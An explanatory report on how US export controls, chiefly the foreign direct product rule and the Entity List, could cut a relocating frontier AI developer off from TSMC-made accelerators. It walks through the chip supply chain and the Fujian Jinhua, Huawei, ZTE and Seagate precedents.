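# How the United States could cut a relocating AI developer off from chips

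## How an AI accelerator is made and which firms can stop it

Companies that develop AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train and run them on accelerators, which are chips built for that work. The United States restricts who may receive the most powerful ones. A US developer that disliked its government's policies enough might try to move its headquarters and operations abroad (a "relocating developer" from here on), order accelerators from a factory in Taiwan and install them in a data centre in a third country. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a paper by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that the government could still intervene even though neither the buyer nor the chips would be in the United States. Chipmakers depend on US equipment and software, and the government could threaten to cut a manufacturer off from both unless it dropped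 the customer. The strength of that threat depends on how much each production step relies on US supplies, and on whether any maker could do without them.

### From a design file to a data centre

Nvidia's Rubin GPU is a good chip to follow, since it is the company's current main accelerator and Nvidia says that the Vera Rubin systems built around it are in full production. (GPU stands for graphics processing unit, a name left over from the chips' first use in video games.)

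Nvidia designs Rubin but owns no factory that could make it. Its engineers use chip-design software, known as electronic design automation (EDA). They describe what the circuit should do, and the software turns that description into a physical layout, simulates it and checks it against the factory's manufacturing rules. Nobody could do this by hand. A Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, on two pieces of silicon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD*. Three suppliers dominate the software. Synopsys and Cadence are Californian, and Siemens EDA has a German parent but grew out of an Oregon company, Mentor Graphics. A designer of leading-edge chips in Paris or Abu Dhabi will almost certainly use US software.

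US companies' sales are also strongest in design. IPMI's *Chips see historic growth amid intensifying global competition* (2026) puts the share of world chip sales held by US-headquartered companies at 53.4% in 2025, their highest since 1984. The design business is expensive to enter. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cost of designing a leading-edge AI GPU at more than $500 million for the 5-nanometre generation and projects more than $700 million at 3 nanometres and below. The nanometre figures are labels for generations of manufacturing technology, with smaller numbers for newer generations. They do not describe the physical size of every feature on the chip, as Market Business News's *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%* notes.

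The finished layout goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs in factories called fabs. Rubin's foundry, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), uses a 3-nanometre process. The fab builds the circuits in layers on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. For each layer, it lays down a film of material, prints a pattern on it with light (lithography), etches away whatever the pattern leaves exposed, and measures the result. After many rounds over several months, it cuts the wafer into dies, the separate pieces of silicon that become chips.

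Each of those operations needs a specialised machine, and a few toolmakers sell nearly all of the good ones. Applied Materials is strong in depositing films, Lam Research in etching and KLA in inspection; all three are Californian. Tokyo Electron of Japan competes with Applied Materials and Lam. ASML, a Dutch company, sells most lithography machines and is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer patterns than the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) ones.

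EUV machines, a critical tool in chipmaking, rely on American parts. Their light source comes from Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML bought in 2013, and an ASML plant in Connecticut makes further modules. The mirrors and the drive laser are German. Even a fab that somehow replaced its Californian etchers and inspection machines would still print its finest layers with US-made light sources. Fabs depend on other countries too. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC's A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) mentions early talks between TSMC and its equipment suppliers about using fewer rare-earth components, in case China restricts them.

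Estimates of how concentrated wafer manufacture is depend on which chips are counted. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives TSMC 72.5% of foundry revenue, and Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* (2026) gives it 73% for the same quarter. Those figures cover chips of every age, including the cheap ones in cars and washing machines. For advanced chips alone, Global Taiwan Institute's *How Taiwan's Chip Industry Navigates US Industrial Policy and Export Controls* puts TSMC above 90% of world capacity. CSIS, which also uses that figure, dates it to 2023, and TSMC's rivals have advanced since then. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel and Samsung both brought 2-nanometre devices to market in the first quarter of 2026. Yole Group's *Status of the Semiconductor Foundry Industry 2026* (2026)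 counts only three companies able to compete at advanced nodes: TSMC, Samsung and Intel.

Rubin also needs memory. Oxman (2026), in testimony to Congress, divides semiconductors into logic chips, which perform calculations, and memory chips. An accelerator's memory has to feed data to its logic very quickly, so manufacturers stack memory dies and place the stacks right beside the processor. Each Rubin GPU carries 288 gigabytes of this high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. Only SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States sell it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) shows SK Hynix's share of the HBM market falling from 64% to 50% in a year while Samsung's more than doubled, so the market is more evenly divided, but among the same three companies. A Chinese company, CXMT, now has 10% of the wider market for DRAM, the type of memory used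 in HBM stacks, but does not appear in Counterpoint's HBM ranking.

Advanced packaging then joins the logic dies to the memory stacks by mounting them side by side on a base with very fine wiring, so that they work almost as one chip. Nvidia uses TSMC's version, CoWoS, which is scarce. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on a call in October 2026 that supply still falls short of demand even though the company adds a lot of capacity every year, according to NOWnews' *台積電法說／魏哲家放話拿下全部生意*. He also said that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that he thought no other company could yet do so, as 张 (2026) reported in *台积电法说会*. These claims may be overstated, since he was describing his own company's product. Nvidia's plans still suggest that packaging is a limit. Its next chip, Rubin Ultra, was rumoured to have four GPU dies,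 but TrendForce's *NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026) relays Taiwanese press reports that Nvidia will stay with two.

The last step is assembly. Manufacturers put 72 Rubin GPUs into a rack with processors, networking, power and liquid cooling. The racks then go to a data centre, where they provide compute, the processing capacity that a developer owns or rents. Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, all Taiwanese, do much of the assembly. This is the easiest step to move, and Nvidia says more than 350 factories in 30 countries are preparing Vera Rubin. A government that wanted to cut off a customer at this step would have to stop many companies, and it has little reason to try, because none of them can build the rack without the GPUs.

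| Step | Leading firms | Latest share or position | US technology in the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon (US) | US firms had 53.4% of all chip sales in 2025, per IPMI | The designs themselves, and the software behind them |
| Chip-design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (German parent, US origins) | These three dominate | Most of the product |
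| Chip-making tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA (US); ASML (Netherlands); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | ASML sells every EUV machine | Deposition, etching and inspection machines; the light source in ASML's EUV machines |
| Wafer manufacture | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 72.5%, 5.9% and 5.4% of foundry revenue, Q2 2026, per TrendForce | US tools and design software |
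| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18%, Q2 2026, per Counterpoint Research | US tools and design software; Micron is itself a US company |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, SPIL (Taiwan); Amkor (US) | TSMC leads and cannot meet demand | US deposition and inspection machines |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Wistron (Taiwan); Dell, HPE, Supermicro (US) | Many firms in many countries | Nvidia's rack design and US-designed chips |

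### Why a custom chip does not get around the problem

A relocating developer that expected Nvidia to refuse its orders might design its own accelerator. Google already has its TPUs and Amazon its Trainium chips, and OpenAI has worked with the US chip designer Broadcom on an accelerator. Kim (2026), in *TSMC Widens Market Share Gap with Samsung*, lists in-house chips at large technology companies and AI start-ups among the main reasons the foundry business is growing.

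But owning a design replaces only the first row of the table. Google and Amazon have no fabs either. To compete with Rubin on speed and electricity use, a custom chip needs a process of about the same generation, HBM from one of the same three suppliers and the same kind of packaging. Wei says that every AI customer now works with TSMC. The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026) quotes a market analyst, Zavier Wong, as saying that every leading AI chip still runs through TSMC's factories, though that leaves out the accelerators Huawei has made in China. TrendForce finds that GPUs and custom accelerators together are filling TSMC's 5-, 4- and 3-nanometre lines. The move to custom chips therefore takes business away from Nvidia but leaves it with TSMC.

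Switching foundries is also slow. Engineers lay out a chip to fit one foundry's process and its rules for spacing and wiring, so moving from TSMC to Samsung means redoing and rechecking much of the physical design. A developer that lost access to TSMC halfway through a project would lose much of the money it had spent on design, as well as its place in the production queue.

### Production inside the United States

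The US government can give orders directly to the operator of a fab on US soil and stop the chips at the border. Leading-edge production in the US is growing, but it does not yet include much of what an AI developer would want to buy.

TSMC's first Arizona fab runs a 4-nanometre process, the generation used for Nvidia's previous accelerator, Blackwell, according to *Fab Tracker Q226* (2026). TSMC has finished building a second fab there for 3-nanometre chips, and Observer reports that volume production will start in the third quarter of 2027. Until then, Rubin's dies come from Taiwan. Intel is already increasing output in Arizona on 18A, its more advanced 2-nanometre-class process, but its first product there is a laptop processor. Samsung plans to open its fab in Taylor, Texas, at the end of 2026.

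Only rough figures are available for production volumes. Blackridge Research's *Top 10 Largest Semiconductor Fabs in the World 2026* (2026) estimates 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month at TSMC's first Arizona fab and 60,000 to 80,000 at Intel's site nearby, but a vendor's list deserves caution. The usual figure for the US share of advanced logic manufacturing, 28%, is a projection for 2032 from a Semiconductor Industry Association study, summarised in *Semiconductors Power the Modern World*. The study counts everything below 10 nanometres as advanced, a much looser standard than Rubin's.

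TSMC's packaging capacity in the United States lags behind its fabs there. In October 2026 it was still evaluating advanced packaging in the country, and wafers from Arizona must be packaged before they can become working accelerators. The Global Taiwan Institute doubts that the Arizona fabs could run at all without inputs from TSMC's main sites in Taiwan. For at least the next year or two, the United States will therefore have to control the newest accelerators while part of their production is overseas.

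### Refusing the chip, or threatening its maker

The simpler option is for the US government to bar Nvidia, AMD or another US seller from supplying a particular buyer. The seller's headquarters, bank accounts and executives are in the United States, so the government can enforce the ban without any foreign company's cooperation. This would probably be enough to cut off a relocating developer that planned to keep buying Nvidia's products.

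It does much less against a developer that has its own chip design and a contract with TSMC. Washington has to threaten the manufacturer instead, with the loss of US machines, spare parts and software unless it stops supplying that developer. Whether the law allows this is a separate question, which depends on how much US technology went into the chip. An accelerator needs every step of the production chain, so a stoppage at any one of them is enough. At the wafer stage, only two of the three capable companies are foreign, and the same is true of high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

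The threat is strong mainly because TSMC would lose far more by defying it than by complying. Nvidia lists 40,000 Rubin GPUs for a 100-megawatt site, so a one-gigawatt data centre would hold about 400,000, or 800,000 large dies. About sixty dies of that size fit on a wafer, so the order would take roughly 13,000 wafers before losses to defects, perhaps a month's work for a fab the size of TSMC's first one in Arizona. TSMC could refuse the order and sell the capacity to another customer the same week. If it defied the threat, it would risk the tools for nearly 20 facilities now in development and a capital budget of $60 billion to $64 billion for 2026. When Washington blacklisted Huawei, Global Taiwan Institute notes, TSMC quickly cut it off and suffered no financial damage, because demand far exceeded supply. However, CSIS cites allegations that Huawei later obtained more than 2 million TSMC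 chips through front companies.

US customers account for nearly 75% of TSMC's business, according to the Taiwanese analyst Liu Pei-chen in 聯合新聞網's *赴德州建第2園區*. If Washington carried out its threat, an embargo on TSMC would cut off chips to Nvidia, Apple and most US AI developers long before it had any lasting effect on one company that had moved abroad. Washington is relying on TSMC to give way before an embargo is needed, and TSMC has good reason to do so as long as the customer it would lose is small and easy to replace.

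## How US law reaches a chip made abroad

The threat to TSMC rests on a US statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the President control the export of items "subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", and their later movement between or within foreign countries, whether the person moving them is American or foreign. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carries out the statute through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which determine when a shipment needs a licence.

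A relocating developer's chips can be subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) without anyone needing a licence to ship them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an exporter whose foreign-made goods are subject to the EAR must still check what they are, where they are going, who will use them and for what, to determine whether they need a licence.

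### Four routes into the regulations

An item is subject to the EAR if it meets any of four conditions. It may be in the United States, even if only in transit. It may be of US origin, wherever it is now. An etching machine made in California is still covered after ten years in a Taiwanese fab, as are the spare parts its maker ships from California. It may be made abroad but contain more than a minimum share of controlled US content. Or it may be the "direct product" of US technology, software or equipment specified in the regulations.

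*Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) Explained* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for Japanese exporters, gives the minimum share of US content as 25% of the item's value for most destinations and 10% for Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria. Only US content that would itself need a licence for the item's destination counts towards that share. Very little would need one for France, so an accelerator built in Taiwan for a French buyer would probably stay below the minimum.

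The direct product rule sets no minimum percentage of US content, so a chip with no American parts can still come under the EAR because of the machines used to make it.

### The direct product test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product Rules* (2022) gathered several versions of the foreign direct product rule from two parts of the EAR into section 734.9. Nearly all of them apply only if an item meets both a product scope and a destination or end-user scope. The product scope covers what the item is and how it was made. The destination or end-user scope covers where the item is going or which companies are involved in the transaction.

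A chip meets the product scope if it is the direct product of US technology or software in certain listed categories. It also does so if the plant that made it, or any "major component" of that plant, is the direct product of such technology or software. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, so a single US inspection machine on the line is probably enough. Hamamoto points out that a Japanese tool also counts if its maker built it from the listed US technology, so chips from a fab that bought only from Tokyo Electron might still fall within the scope.

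The versions differ most in their destinations and end users. The dates below are mostly Hamamoto's.

| Version (paragraph of § 734.9) | When it applies | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| National security (b) | Sensitive items going to listed countries, China and Russia among them | Long-standing |
| Spacecraft and military items (c, d) | Such items going to listed countries | Long-standing |
| Entity List, footnote 1 (e)(1) | Any item, if a company with this footnote takes part; mainly Huawei and its affiliates | May 2020, widened August 2020 |
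| Entity List, footnote 4 (e)(2) | Any item, if a company with this footnote takes part; mainly Chinese supercomputing bodies | October 2022 |
| Chip-making equipment (e)(3), (k) | Certain tools going to China, other embargoed countries or companies with footnote 5 | December 2024 |
| Russia and Belarus (f, g) | A very wide range of items, and deals with military buyers | February to March 2022 |
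| Advanced computing (h) | Accelerators and computers containing them, now anywhere in the world | October 2022, widened November 2023 and January 2025 |
| Supercomputers (i) | Items for supercomputers in China or Macau | October 2022 |
| Iran (j) | Items going to Iran | February 2023 |
| AI model weights (l) | The trained parameters of certain AI models | January 2025, removed November 2026 |

The advanced computing, footnote 1 and footnote 4 versions of the foreign direct product rule pose the greatest threat to a relocating developer. BIS wrote the footnote 1 version to stop foreign foundries from making chips for Huawei, and the equipment versions to stop foreign toolmakers from supplying Chinese fabs.

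### An order from Paris

Take a developer that has reincorporated in France, moved its headquarters to Paris and ordered TSMC-made Rubin GPUs for a data centre near Lyon.

The GPUs easily fall within the rule's product scope. The advanced computing version covers EAR category 3A090, which starts at a set level of processing performance. Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, already had more than three times that performance, and Rubin is much faster. TSMC also makes Rubin to an American design, using US machines.

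They also meet the destination scope, because it now covers the whole world. The worldwide scope comes from the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration said it would not enforce. In July 2026, according to Hamamoto, BIS said it was enforcing the advanced-chip licence requirement only for certain countries and for companies based in China or other embargoed places. An interim final rule then repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes.

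So the Paris order is subject to the EAR. Whether it needs a licence depends on several separate requirements, and on the facts given it triggers none of them:

- BIS requires a licence for accelerators going to certain countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 40 before November, when BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. France is not among them.
- A headquarters test applies anywhere in the world, but only to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Wise (2026), in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, describes the guidance in which BIS confirmed this in May 2026.
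- A new control covers data centres that provide large amounts of compute to companies from those same places. It would matter only if the developer had big Chinese customers, for example.

Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) tells data centres in allied countries that the rule does not ban US chips.

Ordering a chip of the developer's own design is riskier. A fab now needs a licence to ship an advanced AI chip anywhere if the chip's designer is neither "approved" nor "authorized", according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Designers must ask BIS for approval, while authorization depends on meeting set criteria. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) warns that designers headquartered outside Taiwan and two groups of mostly allied countries cannot be authorized. The Paris developer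 could be authorized if it met the other criteria, but one in Tel Aviv or Abu Dhabi would depend on individual approval from BIS.

The choice of country also matters for chips the developer buys. The November rule exempts buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States, so a US company can put accelerators in Singapore without a licence as long as the exporter files monthly reports. A developer that moved its headquarters and parent company to Singapore would lose that exemption, and its suppliers would need a licence from the first shipment.

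An ordinary purchase by a company based in France, though, requires no licence by default, so the US government would need to take new action. The obvious step is to put the developer on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list of parties that may not receive specified items without a licence. BIS could instead impose the same requirement privately, in a letter to the manufacturer. It could also add France to the countries for which a licence is required. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026) allows the Commerce Secretary to add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. But that would burden French buyers in general in order to restrict one company, and the rule presents such designations as a response to the diversion of chips.

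### Orders aimed at one company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first published the Entity List in February 1997 to warn exporters about buyers that might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. According to BIS's *Entity List*, the grounds for listing later grew to include activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee of officials from several departments decides who goes on the list. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires the committee to have "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that a company has taken part in such activities or poses a significant risk of doing so.

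If the US government regarded advanced AI models as a strategic asset, it could probably justify acting against a developer for moving abroad. None of the regulation's five examples, which include supporting terrorism, supplying weapons and obstructing BIS inspections, resembles a company that has simply left. But the examples are only illustrations, and "foreign policy interests" is a loose phrase. The justification would be easier if the developer had taken controlled technology with it or planned to serve a rival state.

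Once a company is on the Entity List, its suppliers need a licence whenever it is the purchaser, a consignee or the end user of an item named in its entry. Entries usually name everything subject to the EAR. Before January 2025, an accelerator that TSMC made for a French company in France would normally have fallen outside the advanced computing rule, and an ordinary Entity List entry would not have covered it. The rule now applies worldwide, so every such accelerator is already subject to the EAR and an ordinary entry is enough to require a licence.

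Footnote 1 or 4 on a company's entry extends the rule to foreign-made items of any category, provided that their production has the specified link to US technology. That could include the plain processors, network chips and disk drives that a data centre also needs. Neither footnote is limited by its wording to Chinese companies, so BIS could use either against a developer in Paris. Footnote 3 marks Russian and Belarusian military buyers, and footnote 5 concerns chip-making equipment.

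Subsidiaries are a weak point. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List and its footnotes to foreign companies at least half-owned by listed ones, but it soon suspended that change until 9 November 2026. Hamamoto reports that the United States and China have announced a longer suspension, to 10 January 2027. While the change is suspended, BIS must list a developer's foreign subsidiaries one by one or show that they are acting as fronts.

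A licence letter is quicker and less public than an Entity List entry, but needs the same kind of factual basis. BIS can use one to tell a supplier that it needs a licence to send specified items to a particular party. Only two senior officials can authorise such a notice, and they may give it orally if a written version follows within two working days. The letter binds only its recipient, so BIS would have to write to both TSMC and Samsung to restrict a developer's supply from both foundries.

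A denial order is harsher because it bars a company from taking part in transactions in items subject to the EAR and bars others from supplying it with those items. BIS normally imposes one as a penalty for breaking the rules. It can also issue a temporary order, for up to 180 days at a time, to prevent a violation it believes is imminent.

The Chinese telecoms company ZTE shows how much damage a denial order can do. In 2017 it admitted sending US equipment to Iran illegally and accepted large fines and a suspended seven-year denial order. BIS activated the order in April 2018, after finding that ZTE had falsely claimed to have disciplined the employees involved. ZTE depended on US chips for its phones and network equipment, and within about a month it announced that its main operations had ceased. BIS lifted the order in July, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion, placed $400 million in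 escrow and replaced its leadership. A relocating developer might not have broken any rule, so BIS might have no grounds to issue a denial order against it. An order would also hurt a developer more slowly, since it could keep using the accelerators it already had, while ZTE needed new parts for every phone it made.

### Where the developer is incorporated

BIS cannot put a US-incorporated company on the Entity List. The December 2024 version of section 744.11 expressly rules out listing any "U.S. person", which the EAR defines to include companies organised under US law and their foreign branches. The statute requires the Commerce Department to keep a list of "foreign persons", so BIS would have difficulty removing the limit just by rewriting its regulation.

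A developer can therefore have its headquarters abroad and still be a US person. If it moved its executives to Paris but remained a Delaware corporation, BIS could not put it on the Entity List, but almost every other US law would still reach it. If it reincorporated in France, the new parent would be a foreign person and BIS could list it, though any American subsidiary it left behind would still be a US person. A French subsidiary of a Delaware parent is already foreign, so BIS could in principle list it even before the parent moved.

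The other orders depend less on where a company is incorporated. BIS can impose a denial order on an American company that breaks the rules. It is less clear whether it can send suppliers a licence letter about one. The ban on listing US persons concerns the list, while the paragraph on letters refers only to "a certain party". BIS might argue that it could send TSMC a letter about a Delaware company, but the developer could reasonably reply that the ban covers letters too, since the same section governs both tools.

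To escape US control completely, the developer would have to become a foreign company, and the US could then add it to the Entity List. If it stayed American to avoid the list, it would gain little by moving.

### What a supplier risks

BIS would punish the supplier first for an illegal shipment, rather than the developer. The statute allows a civil fine per violation of roughly $375,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Wilful violations are crimes, and individuals can face up to 20 years in prison. A supplier can be liable without being certain about its customer, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable.

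Seagate's case is the closest to TSMC's position, because it concerned foreign-made goods. Seagate kept supplying disk drives to Huawei after the 2020 rule, while its two main competitors stopped. It argued that its drives, made in Asia, were not direct products of US equipment. BIS disagreed, citing the equipment on Seagate's production lines. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over about 7.4 million drives, worth roughly $1.1 billion, and accepted a suspended denial order of the kind that had nearly put ZTE out of business.

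Cadence, the chip-design software company, pleaded guilty in 2025 to selling to a Chinese military university that bought under another name. It paid more than $140 million in criminal and civil penalties on about $45 million of sales. In 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for sending machines to the Chinese foundry SMIC through its South Korean subsidiary without licences. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the maximum under that statutory formula. Both companies are American, so their cases are weaker evidence of how BIS would treat a Taiwanese foundry, but they suggest that routing a sale through another company or country is a poor defence.

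A fine alone might not deter TSMC. At a commonly reported price of about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer, the 13,000 wafers for a one-gigawatt data centre would cost about $260 million. A fine of twice that would be $520 million, less than 1% of TSMC's capital budget for 2026. TSMC would fear a denial order more, because it would cut off the company's US supplies. BIS could also put TSMC on the Entity List, because it is a foreign company. The preamble to the November rule mentions Entity List designations and temporary export prohibitions for foreign persons who help others evade the new controls, though that passage is about China.

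### Challenges in court and from other governments

A listed developer could not count on US courts to overturn its listing. Companies usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside arbitrary decisions and requires agencies to seek public comment on new rules. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most BIS decisions from those provisions, so BIS can add a company to the Entity List without warning. BIS does not have to offer a hearing before listing a company, although it normally must before imposing a fine or a denial order as a penalty. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it.

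A company can still sue BIS, but only for exceeding the powers that Congress gave it or for violating the Constitution. Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang that BIS had listed over alleged forced labour, made the first argument but failed to win a preliminary injunction. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled that it could hear such a claim, but that the company would have to show a clear violation of a specific limit in the statute. A relocated AI developer would probably have a better constitutional case than Esquel if it still had property in the United States, because courts have sometimes granted due process rights to foreign organisations on that basis. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and the developer could run short of chips while it waited for a ruling.

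BIS has a weaker legal claim to control computing services than chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it believed it needed one. In the November rule, BIS claims much of that authority anyway. A developer that only rented compute from a foreign cloud company could therefore raise an objection that a chip buyer could not.

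Other governments' more basic objection is that the United States has no right to regulate foreign companies' dealings with each other. International law usually allows a state to regulate conduct on its territory, the conduct of its own nationals and, more controversially, foreign conduct that harms it. When TSMC sells a chip to a French company, the seller, the buyer and the sale are all foreign. The United States replies that its technology remains subject to its conditions and that the shipment threatens its security. European governments rejected similar reasoning in 1982, when the Reagan administration tried to stop companies in Europe from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. They argued that goods and technology have no nationality, so a machine's American origin could not bring its foreign owner under US law.

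The same year, a court in The Hague ordered Sensor Nederland, a Dutch subsidiary of a US company, to deliver equipment for the pipeline, which it had refused to do because of the American ban. The court found that the United States had no jurisdiction over the sale. The case depended on Sensor's American ownership and not on the technology in its products, so it is not a direct precedent for the foreign direct product rule. A French developer might still use the same reasoning in a European court, but a judgment in the developer's favour would do little for TSMC, because the court could not make US companies send TSMC spare parts.

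## Fujian Jinhua and Huawei, a factory and a customer cut off

In 2018 the US government cut Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese memory factory, off from American equipment, and the factory reportedly stopped production within months. In 2020 it extended its rules to the chips that TSMC made for Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms networks, and TSMC gave up a customer that probably brought in about an eighth of its revenue. No foundry is known to have lost its tools for refusing to drop a customer. Anyone who expects TSMC to drop a relocating AI developer therefore has to combine the two cases, using Jinhua as evidence of what a chipmaker would lose by refusing and Huawei as evidence of how it would choose.

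### A memory factory loses its suppliers

Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit is a state-owned company in Jinjiang, on China's south-east coast. It started in February 2016 with $5.6 billion from the national and provincial governments, when China wanted to make 70% of its own semiconductors by 2025. Jinhua planned to make DRAM and had the money for a factory, but it had no DRAM manufacturing process, so it turned to United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), a Taiwanese foundry, which sent about 300 engineers.

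Micron believed the process was its own, and in December 2017 it sued UMC and Jinhua in California. According to Lawfare, Micron claimed that they had lured engineers from its Taiwanese operations with raises and bonuses, and that the engineers had taken some 900 files. The two companies sued Micron in China. In July 2018 a court in Fujian, the province that had helped pay for Jinhua, barred two Micron subsidiaries from making, selling or importing certain memory modules in China.

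BIS put Jinhua on the Entity List on 30 October 2018. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (2018) gave largely economic reasons. Jinhua was close to opening a lot of DRAM capacity, probably with US technology, and the department argued that this threatened the long-term viability of the American companies that supply memory for military systems. Douglas Jacobson, a Washington trade lawyer, called the move unprecedented, according to DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*. If the committee could treat cheap competition for Micron as a national security risk, it could probably treat the departure of a leading AI company as one too, though Jinhua had also been accused of theft.

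According to International Trade Compliance Update, the listing required suppliers to get a licence for every item subject to the EAR, with a presumption of denial and no exceptions. Jinhua had bought its equipment mainly from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and press reports at the time said the toolmakers' engineers left Jinjiang within days. UMC suspended the partnership, and by early 2019 about 200 of its 300 engineers had gone back to Taiwan. Jinhua reportedly stopped production in March, five months after the listing and before it had reached volume output.

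The toolmakers lost very little. KLA's chief executive, Rick Wallace, expected no financial impact in 2018 or 2019, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. restricts exports to Chinese semiconductor firm Fujian Jinhua*. They would lose much more if Washington cut off TSMC, one of the largest buyers of their machines. Jinhua's case is therefore good evidence that Washington will cut off a small foreign factory whose business American companies can do without, but much weaker evidence that it would cut off TSMC.

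It is also hard to tell how much of the damage to Jinhua came from the listing alone. McGuire (2025), in *Protecting the Foundation*, calls Jinhua the first Chinese chipmaker that the United States restricted from buying American chip-making tools, and says the listing nearly put it out of business. Chris McGuire worked on technology controls at the White House and the State Department, and he was urging Congress to tighten them. But within a few weeks Jinhua lost both its American toolmakers and the team from Taiwan's UMC that was developing its process. Either loss might have stopped a factory that had never made a DRAM chip in volume. UMC also had reasons of its own to leave, since the US Justice Department announced criminal charges against both companies two days after the listing.

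The government failed to convict Jinhua on those charges. UMC pleaded guilty in October 2020 to receiving and possessing a stolen trade secret, paid a $60 million fine and agreed to help the prosecutors. Micron announced a global settlement with Jinhua in December 2023, according to Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. In February 2024 Maxine Chesney, a federal judge in San Francisco, acquitted Jinhua after a trial without a jury. She found that prosecutors had failed to prove that it misappropriated Micron's data, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese chip maker cleared of spying charges*. The acquittal came more than five years after Jinhua was listed and did not undo the listing, which requires much less proof than a conviction.

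Jinhua survived, but as a minor supplier of an old product. Its factory was meant to produce $6 billion worth of memory a year. By late 2024 the trade press was naming it, along with CXMT, among the Chinese companies selling DDR4 memory at very low prices. DDR4 came onto the market in 2014, and the leading makers were already moving away from it. Little is public about how much Jinhua makes or how it keeps its machines running.

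### Why a fab needs its toolmakers after the sale

After a chip-making machine arrives at a fab, the toolmaker's engineers assemble it, connect it to gas, power and vacuum lines, and spend weeks or months adjusting it until it treats every wafer the same way. In a new fab, they also work with the fab's staff on the recipe for each step, meaning the gas flows, temperatures and timings that give a usable result. Jinhua lost its toolmakers' engineers at this stage, when a factory needs them most.

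An established fab depends on them less, but its machines wear out quickly. An etching machine cuts into silicon with a reactive gas that also eats away at the inside of the machine, so technicians have to replace its rings and linings on a schedule. The gas chamber in a DUV laser lasts for tens of billions of pulses. An EUV machine produces light by hitting tin droplets with a laser, and the tin slowly dirties the mirror that collects the light. Inspection machines drift and need recalibrating. The toolmaker usually also owns and updates the control software and helps diagnose faults, sometimes remotely.

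McGuire notes that deposition machines add material one atomic layer at a time, and that even one layer too many or too few can ruin a whole production run. A fab also cannot skip a step, so if every machine of one type fails, unfinished wafers pile up at that step and no chips come out. Servicing the machines is therefore a large business. Applied Materials' services division, which also sells spare parts and some older equipment, took in about $6.2 billion in its 2024 financial year.

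SMIC, China's largest foundry, is a clearer example than Jinhua of what happens to a working fab without this help. In October 2022 the United States restricted Americans from servicing equipment at advanced Chinese fabs, and American toolmakers stopped both on-site and remote support. McGuire reports that SMIC South, which has China's largest 7-nanometre production line, still kept operating, added capacity and improved its yield, the share of chips that work. He attributes this partly to toolmakers in allied countries, which continued to supply and service its equipment. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running at all without ASML's technicians.

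So a fab can run for years without American service if Dutch and Japanese companies keep helping. That weakens the American threat when Washington acts alone. TSMC would still be in a worse position than SMIC, because it sells the newest chips and needs new machines for each generation. According to McGuire, even ASML and Tokyo Electron depend on American parts for their best machines. Without US supplies, TSMC might keep making its current chips for some time, but it would have great trouble building the fabs for its next ones, and its customers would expect that.

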